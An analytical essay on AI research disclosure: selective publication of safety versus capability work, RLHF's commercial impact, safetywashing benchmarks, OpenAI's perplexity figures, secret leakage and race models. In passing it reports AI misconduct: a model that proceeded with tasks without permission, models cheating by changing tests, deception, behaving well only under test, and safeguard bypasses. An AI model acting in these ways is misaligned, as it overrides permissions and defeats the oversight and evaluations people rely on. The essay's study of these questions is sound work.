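People who accept the warnings about publishing powerful methods but also think secrecy about safety is dangerous tend to favour selective disclosure, under which companies publish research that makes AI safer and withhold research that makes it more capable. OpenAI took roughly this view in its 2018 charter. It expected to publish less, but thought that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the company's aims and promised to work with other developers on new risks, but didn't mention publishing research.

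Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was more explicit, saying that the company generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up capabilities progress. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By 2024, according to Albergotti, Anthropic's stated reason for not publishing was competition.

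The general idea behind selective disclosure is called differential technology development. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments, funders and companies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it, such as defences, safety features and safer substitutes. Their example is climate policy, which promotes low-emission technologies ahead of others. They trace the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

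Suppose dangerous models will arrive in 60 months and a reliable way of controlling them in 66 (the numbers are invented), leaving a six-month gap in which the models can't be reliably controlled. Publishing a paper on cheaper training might bring the models forward by two months and the control method by half a month, because safety researchers could also run more experiments. The gap would grow to seven and a half months. A paper on detecting deception might bring the control method forward by three months and the models by one, shrinking the gap to four months. On this reasoning, the deception paper is worth publishing even though it slightly speeds up capability research.

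The approach only works if people can foresee what a technology will do and can affect when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. The original version of their paper called the approach a principle, and the revised version calls it a consideration to weigh alongside others. Foresight is probably the harder condition for a company deciding what to publish, because the company has to judge a finding before anyone has used it.

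### Why it might suit companies

Companies give up less under selective disclosure than under full openness. Few customers choose a chatbot because its developer is good at detecting deception, so a month's lead in that research may be worth very little. If a company would lose a six-month lead worth $0.5 million a month but gain $20 million in recruitment and reputation, it should publish under the publication rule. The same company would withhold a training method whose lead was worth $10 million a month. It could therefore adopt selective disclosure purely out of self-interest.

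Companies also have a reason to help their rivals avoid accidents. If one developer's model caused a disaster, customers might lose trust in every developer's models, and governments might restrict them all. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's accident will cost it $500 million next year, and that publishing a safety method would cut the chance to 8%. Publishing is then worth $10 million to the company, not counting any gain in reputation. The company gets this benefit only if the rival uses the method.

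But V isn't always low for a safety finding, and it may rise as models become harder to control. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission. If another company had found and published a fix, OpenAI might have sold the model months sooner. When a safety problem keeps a product off the market, the solution is commercially valuable, and whoever discovers it has the usual reason to hide it. Some safety findings also embarrass the company that makes them, which can affect whether it publishes them.

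Anthropic argued in 2023 that much safety research has to use large models, because some problems appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them. If a company publishes such research but withholds the model and its training details, outsiders may be unable to check the results.

### A safety method that helped sell chatbots

Anthropic uses finer categories than safety and capability. It calls methods that train models to behave better "alignment capabilities", and work that examines whether models really are aligned and whether those methods succeed "alignment science". It acknowledges that alignment capabilities are often economically valuable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and became a basis of commercial chatbots.

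A language model fresh from its initial training continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may well respond with more questions. To change this with RLHF, developers have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. The developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

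**1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. They usually also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train it on their judgments. He expected this to fail in important ways, for instance when an action looks good to the judges but isn't. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study those failures and try more ambitious methods. His team applied the method to language models, and some members began adapting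 the results for OpenAI's products. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two years after Christiano left.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended this research against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that people would have developed RLHF anyway, that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that safety researchers are a small share of the field and cause only a small share of its progress. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

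In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had caused far less excitement despite being available for well over a year. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He also doubted that others were about to develop RLHF, because the only capability-focused company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

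Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. After the critic explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total investment of $200–500 billion, Christiano accepted that an increase of 2–5% was plausible. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Their views were closer than they had first seemed, though the critic thought this money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most investment did.

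The evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed is poor. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, and other commenters pointed out that the newer model might also have had different training data. The critic's best example was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became known for hostile replies in early 2023. Relying on an outsider's guess, he thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He also thought the result was too erratic to sell. If he was right, Sydney would be good evidence that RLHF mattered commercially.

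Anthropic maintains that RLHF was safety research, because its later safety methods would have been impossible without it. It adds that developers may do more safety work if they see that it can make models more valuable. Neither Anthropic nor Christiano is a neutral judge, because Anthropic sells chatbots trained with RLHF and Christiano helped to invent it.

Most of this argument is about whether OpenAI should have developed RLHF, not whether it should have published the method. If OpenAI had developed RLHF in secret, it could still have released ChatGPT and set off the same rush of investment. Secrecy would mainly have slowed rivals who wanted to build something similar. It would also have limited outside safety researchers to examining the method's faults through finished products. The RLHF case therefore shows that a safety method can have a large V, but it is weaker evidence that publishing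 the method did harm. Nobody has measured how many months of safety progress publication brought.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Experiments can partly settle whether a piece of research improves safety or just makes a model better at everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) follow general ability.

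Ren and colleagues began with 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

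| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the sort of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31% |
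| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −86% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated more strongly than that with general ability. The results were similar when the researchers used training compute instead of general ability, so a company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

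Small differences in how researchers measure a property can completely change the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is therefore as well calibrated as one that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.0475 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

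Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. They say companies may do this for public relations and researchers may do it to win grants. People also tend to assume that anything a safety team produces is safety research. Under selective disclosure, a company could also mislabel a useful safety method as "capability research" and keep it secret.

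However, the correlations show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, not that publishing safety research makes models more capable. A method for raising TruthfulQA scores might not improve a model's mathematics, for example. To learn whether a safety method improves capability, researchers would have to test a model's general abilities before and after applying it.

The results also depend on the tests and models available in 2024. Several models came from the same families, and none were the reasoning models that companies have released since. Ren and colleagues left out research on interpretability (which they call transparency) and hidden backdoors because those fields had no well-established benchmarks. "Around half" is a finding about popular benchmarks, not the share of safety research that is really capability research. Their criticism of alignment theory as "counterproductive"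 goes further than the data support, since much of that theory concerns problems that no benchmark yet measures.

They have better evidence for their claim that people can't reliably tell by argument alone which test scores will rise with capability. Models' resistance to older text tricks, such as misspellings and paraphrases, mostly rose with capability, but their resistance to jailbreaks didn't, even though the arguments for studying the two sound similar. MIRI had the same trouble deciding which of its ideas were safe to publish. If experts often misjudge finished benchmarks, a company's publication committee will probably misjudge new methods too.

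### Four findings a company might make

Findings labeled "safety research" differ greatly in how they affect rivals and attackers. The table lists four invented examples with a rough judgment of each. "Cheating" here means that a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by changing the tests its code is supposed to pass.

| Finding | Gain to rivals' products | Gain to safety elsewhere | Gain to attackers |
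|---|---|---|---|
| A test for deception | Small | Large | Small |
| A training method that reduces cheating | Large | Large | Small |
| An interpretability tool | Small to moderate | Moderate to large | Small |
| A way around safeguards | Small | Large once a repair exists | Large at first |

Tests for deception are the best argument for sharing safety research while withholding capability research. They reveal a fault in a model without showing how to build a better one, and every developer and outside evaluator can use them. To check that a test works, researchers may need to train a model to deceive. Anthropic said it would do such work on small models and not on any capable of serious harm.

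The method that reduces cheating is much harder to classify. Customers will pay for a coding assistant that fixes their program, so a rival could make money from the method almost immediately. It is still safety research, since a more capable model that cheats may do much more damage than faking a test result. A company that publishes only what its rivals can't sell would keep this method secret, and other developers' models would go on cheating. An embargo would work better for this method, because the company that discovered it could profit from it for a few months and then share it.

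Interpretability tools help people work out how a model produces its answers. Anthropic hopes these tools will eventually detect models that behave well only because they recognise a test. University researchers can use the tools on open-weight models at fairly low cost. But interpretability research can also explain why a model is good at something, which might help someone improve that ability. For example, Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism that seems to account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Rivals probably gain less from the average interpretability paper than from a better training method, but some papers will be exceptions.

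A method for bypassing safeguards doesn't help anyone build a better model, but anyone can use it to misuse an existing one. A company that finds one should tell other affected developers before it tells the public, as security researchers do with software flaws. If it has also found a fix, it can share both. Publishing the details immediately because they count as safety research would be a mistake, especially if the method works on open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

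A company that discloses research selectively needs to ask who could use a finding and how soon, as well as what kind of research it is. These extra questions make the policy more sensible but also give the company more room to favour its own interests.

### Publishing a measurement without the method

A company can also reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it made them. Such disclosures aren't safety research in the usual sense, but they don't give rivals a method to copy. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published a measure of its progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Frontier developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics,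 wants an AI speed limit*.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, finds its logarithm, reverses the sign and averages over the whole text:

**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)**

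N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI tested its models on samples of its own code that it had kept out of their training, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The major mathematical results began with a model that scored about 0.76. He expects more such abilities at around 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

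Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the AI testing organisation METR, examined the figures for the 13 models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At that pace, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The figures show rivals how far OpenAI has come without showing them how to catch up. He attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, but doesn't say what the research discovered.

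Still, a measurement can help capability research by showing that an approach works. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) welcomed the disclosure as rare openness from a closed laboratory and took it as evidence that pretraining is still improving. A company unsure whether to spend more on pretraining might now do so. Anthropic had a similar concern in 2023, when it said it would be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even without publishing how it achieved them.

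OpenAI accepted this risk because it wants developers to agree on common limits. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would promise not to exceed a certain level, measured by perplexity and other tests, until they had reached a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on another limit. He wants this partly because he expects AI to start making major discoveries about pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research will keep up. PYMNTS notes that he proposed no figure or date for the first limit, and companies would also need a way to enforce it.

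Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for such a limit. It covers only pretraining, and Pachocki himself points out that having a model reason before it answers greatly increases its abilities without improving its score. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Companies that reached the limit could also shift their effort to later stages of training.

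Scores from different companies are hard to compare too. Mint's *Explained* says that a comparison needs the same text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. Suppose one model divides 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another divides it into 200 longer tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the code equally well, even though the first has a better score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the choice of tokens.

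Microsoft could compare its model directly because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a common text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's own code is an odd choice for a general standard, and outsiders can't repeat the test without access to it. Pachocki says he used it because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, and accepts that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2.

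There are also doubts about the graph. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI progress, worries that the sudden improvement in 2026 may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. He also questions whether lower perplexity caused the leap in mathematics, since many other things were improving too.

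The disclosure is still useful despite these objections, because even if outsiders can't compare two companies' scores, they can see whether one company's models are improving faster than before. That would help governments and safety researchers decide how urgently to act, which is why Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. He thinks Anthropic may have to wait until at least 14 December, because it recently sold shares to the public and American securities law makes new disclosures risky during that period.

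Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI's decision to publish the numbers shows they can't be very commercially sensitive. That is probably true for OpenAI, whose results were impressive and likely to attract recruits and investors. A company with disappointing results would have more to lose by publishing them, so when disclosure is voluntary, outsiders may think too well of the companies that stay silent, or know too little to judge them.

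## How long research secrets last, and who is kept out

In the publication rule, L, the months of lead lost by publishing, can't be longer than the time the secret would have lasted anyway.

The usual benchmark for how long secrets last is the economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. But knowing how a product worked didn't mean rivals could make it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that copying one cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long.

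### How methods escape without papers

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists staff moves, gossip and piecing together public hints as ways AI companies copy each other's methods. Researchers move both to and from the richest companies, but those companies pay best. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably spread secrets faster among the leading American companies than from those companies to anyone else.

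Engineers also share know-how with rivals deliberately. Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel companies in the 1980s for *Cooperation Between Rivals*. Most of the companies were small mills that melted scrap, and ten of the 11 routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. That person would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and he expected help in return. One company kept a minor rolling technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

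AI researchers have many chances to do the same, though nobody has counted how often they do. If they behave like the steel engineers, small tricks will spread quickly and the most valuable methods will stay secret longest.

Secrets also leak through suppliers. The steel mills' equipment suppliers were quick to notice a modified machine and tell other customers about it. AI companies share suppliers too, including firms that hire people to write and grade training data. These firms can see what a developer is trying to teach its models. When Meta bought nearly half of one of them, Scale AI, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI pulled back from working with it. Reuters reported that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research plans.

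A rival can copy a model's behaviour by training on its answers, without learning how the developer produced it. This is called distillation, and it only works if the developer lets people use the model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Epoch AI roughly estimates that one of them, MiniMax, may have collected about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold, and says the evidence is patchy.

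Sometimes rivals only need to know that a result is possible to start reproducing it. After DeepMind showed in late 2020 how well AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes, a small academic team built a partial imitation within seven months. The team knew the outline of the design but not the details, and its system scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning text. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within two weeks.

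Research secrets can also be stolen. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had gained access in early 2023 to an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology, but not to the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Outsiders can't estimate how common such thefts are, because a victim may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one.

A company that blocks one of these routes may gain less time than it expects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month a rival has an 8% chance of learning a method from a new recruit, a 4% chance of hearing it in conversation and a 12% chance of discovering it independently. If these chances don't affect each other, the secret lasts four and a half months on average. If the company stopped every leak through recruits, the secret would last a little over six months.

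### What the open-weight lag measures

Nobody can directly observe when a rival learns a secret, so people often look at how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated this gap for January to May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025. It would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with.

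The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has separately estimated the gap in hacking ability. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models from most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities. A newer estimate from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the lag on Epoch's own cyber index at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

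The performance lag could be much longer or shorter than the life of the secrets behind it. In the case of DeepSeek's R1, the secret was gone well before the lag closed. DeepSeek had a working method for training a reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced o1. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an open model matched o1's first version only after eight and a half months, when DeepSeek released an improved R1.

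Computing power explains part of the difference. A company that learned a method on the day of a rival's release might still need three months for a new training run, and a company with a tenth of the rival's computing power may not catch up even if it knows everything the rival knows.

A developer can close the gap with a rival by training on the answers of the rival's model, even if the rival's methods stay secret. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3. K3 does very well on general benchmarks, but it scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 76% for the leading American models. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*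 suggests that this would explain the pattern, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and there would have been few such answers to copy. The scores would also make sense if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking.

Release dates also distort the lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so rivals that seemed a year behind at its release were actually further behind. Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure for the lag is probably too low, since the leading companies don't always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can train for. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable for their daily work, although K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks.

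Even a perfectly measured lag would describe only the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes when the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. L depends on the second, which nobody can measure in advance.

### Technique or computing power

If the leaders are ahead mainly because they have more computers, publishing their methods would cost them less than they fear. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated the computing power behind each model from its number of parameters and the amount of text used to train it, and then fitted this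 equation:

**ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(c) + period + company + model**

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and c is training compute. The left side is the score in log-odds, which accounts for gains being harder to achieve near 100%. The period term captures progress across the whole field, the company term captures how much better a developer's models do than their compute and date would predict, and the model term captures the variation that the other terms don't explain. The estimated b was 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

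In the main estimates, company effects explained 14–18% of the differences between models, and compute explained 32%. When company effects are converted into equivalent amounts of compute, Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as them. Efficiency varied nearly as much within companies. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

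At the frontier, though, technique mattered much less. The table breaks down the improvement from the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (which scored 30%), to the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (85%). The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress across the field | +0.7 |
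| Company technique | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while technique contributed far more to the performance of small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and the companies' own techniques and general progress contributed about equally to that drop.

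These results are least reliable for the most secretive companies. Closed developers rarely disclose the data this calculation needs, so the researchers relied on one website's estimates for 16 models. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is about eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, which xAI released later. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute assumed, about 0.8 of the 2.9 points would be attributed to the model's own features instead of to compute. The main pattern held when the researchers left out those 16 models, but that removed most of the companies whose secrets are in question. OpenAI's estimated advantage in technique over small developers is roughly tenfold, but the margin of error is so wide that the advantage could be zero or several hundredfold.

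The study also leaves out reasoning models, which came from the most important new method of the period. When the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute still mattered most. "Progress across the field" can also include unpublished methods. If a trick spread from OpenAI to Google and Anthropic through recruits and never appeared in a paper, it would still be counted as shared.

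Still, the finding about compute is probably broadly right, and it changes which readers matter in L. Only a handful of companies with enormous data centres could use a paper on training very large models, and technique may account for much of the remaining difference between them. Those companies are also the most likely to learn the method without the paper, because they can hire people who know it.

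### What the law can stop

Trade-secret law forbids taking or revealing a secret improperly. It doesn't stop a rival from discovering it independently, or from working it out by studying a product obtained lawfully. Developers' terms of service usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, but a developer has to identify a customer who breaks this rule and then enforce the contract, possibly in another country.

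Some employers try to prevent leaks with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce these clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. Courts in some other states may block a new job merely because the recruit will inevitably draw on what he or she knows, but California's courts won't. A researcher there can therefore leave one frontier developer and start at another within days, as long as the old employer's documents stay behind.

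British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they consider it reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year, in some cases paying them not to work. A year is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag, so much of what those people knew would be out of date by the time they started their next job. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on most non-competes in 2024, but a Texas court struck it down before it took effect, and the commission stopped defending it in September 2025.

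Companies in California have to sue over the secrets themselves, which is difficult. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees to get source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged enough wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

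Prosecutors have done better when someone copied files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each upload left a record, but there is no such record when a researcher remembers which of twenty experiments worked, even though that knowledge may be more valuable.

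### Who is still kept out

All these routes favour people who already work in the industry. Von Hippel points out that the steel engineers shared know-how only with people who could share some in return. A university group has little to offer a frontier developer in exchange for its training methods, and it can't match the salary of someone who knows them.

Governments are slightly better placed to learn companies' secrets. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. American law also protects employees who report a suspected crime to officials in confidence, even if they reveal a trade secret. But most regulators have no such recruits, and anyone they do hire can't lawfully share a former employer's secrets just because the information would be useful. Officials who haven't worked at an AI developer may not know which documents to ask for. The public learns the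 least, because even independent evaluators with access to a company's confidential information may have to leave it out of their reports.

A company's secrets can therefore reach its competitors while staying hidden from everyone else. Three companies might all know a method that no university has read about, and none of their researchers could ask outsiders to check it for faults. Publication helps outsiders learn about such methods and check them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by James Adams, Roger Clemmons and Paula Stephan, used citations to measure how quickly ideas spread through the American economy. Companies took up each other's published science after 3.3 years on average and each other's technology after 4.8 years, while academic science spread even faster. Ideas spread much more quickly in AI, but probably in the same order.

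Under the publication rule, a secret can lose nearly all its commercial value without ever becoming public. Once rivals have a method, L falls to zero, but B falls too. A two-year-old method that every competitor already uses won't impress recruits, and somebody would have to spend weeks writing it up and getting it approved. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, an open model had matched GPT-4o by December 2024, yet OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the architecture of even the original GPT-4.

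Defenders of secrecy reply that a few months is a long time in AI. The average gap Epoch AI found in early 2026 was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic between them have recently released a model every 51 days on average, so a four-month lead covers at least two releases. A developer can win customers in that time, and it may extend its lead if its models speed up its own research.

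Months also matter for security. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download an equally capable model without working safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. With such tools available, delaying a dangerous model's release by even a few weeks could help defenders.

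A few months of secrecy gives less support to the strategic argument. At Aschenbrenner's estimated rate of progress, keeping four months of better algorithms secret is equivalent to having about 1.4 times the computing power, and seven months about 1.9 times. That is a useful advantage over a rival with similar data centres, but much smaller than the tenfold gap in computing power that Epoch AI describes between the leading companies and many of their Chinese competitors.

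## Whether publication speeds up or slows down a race

In a technology race, each developer gains a lot from finishing first and can finish sooner by taking more risk. A company might skip two months of safety testing to release a model before its rival. The rival then has less time, so it skips some of its own tests, and both take risks that neither would have taken alone. Supporters of secrecy say publishing research makes this worse, because it helps companies that are behind catch up. Some supporters of openness say publishing makes the race safer, because a company gains less from being ahead if everyone gets its results.

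Researchers have built mathematical models to check this reasoning, and the models give different answers, partly because they cover different kinds of disclosure. When a company publishes how it trained an AI model, rivals learn a method they can use to build something better. If it publishes only how good the model is, they learn its position in the race, meaning how far ahead or behind they are, but not how to build anything new. OpenAI's pretraining scores, described earlier, revealed its position and very little about its methods.

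### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

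| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI works | 1 − enmity |
| Disaster | 0 |

Enmity also runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and each knows both numbers. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 1.0, and the weaker team could beat it by cutting its own safety to 0.19. The weaker team would prefer that 19% chance of success to losing, which gains it nothing. So the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.3, raising its score to 1.2, which the weaker team can match only with no safety at all. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability had been 0.5, the stronger team could have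 won while being perfectly safe.

In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Teams that don't know the gap have to guess. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

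| What each team knows | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that might already be ahead has little reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams know one another's capabilities as well, even a very strong team cuts its safety if a rival is close behind, so full information is the most dangerous case in the middle column. In the last column, where the teams dislike each other less, knowing only one's own capability is more dangerous than full information.

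The model holds the teams' capabilities fixed, so they find out only where they stand in the race and never learn methods from one another. The paper is therefore not a general argument against openness.

### When it helps to know where rivals are

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write about states developing dangerous military technology, including AI, and give the chance that A beats B as

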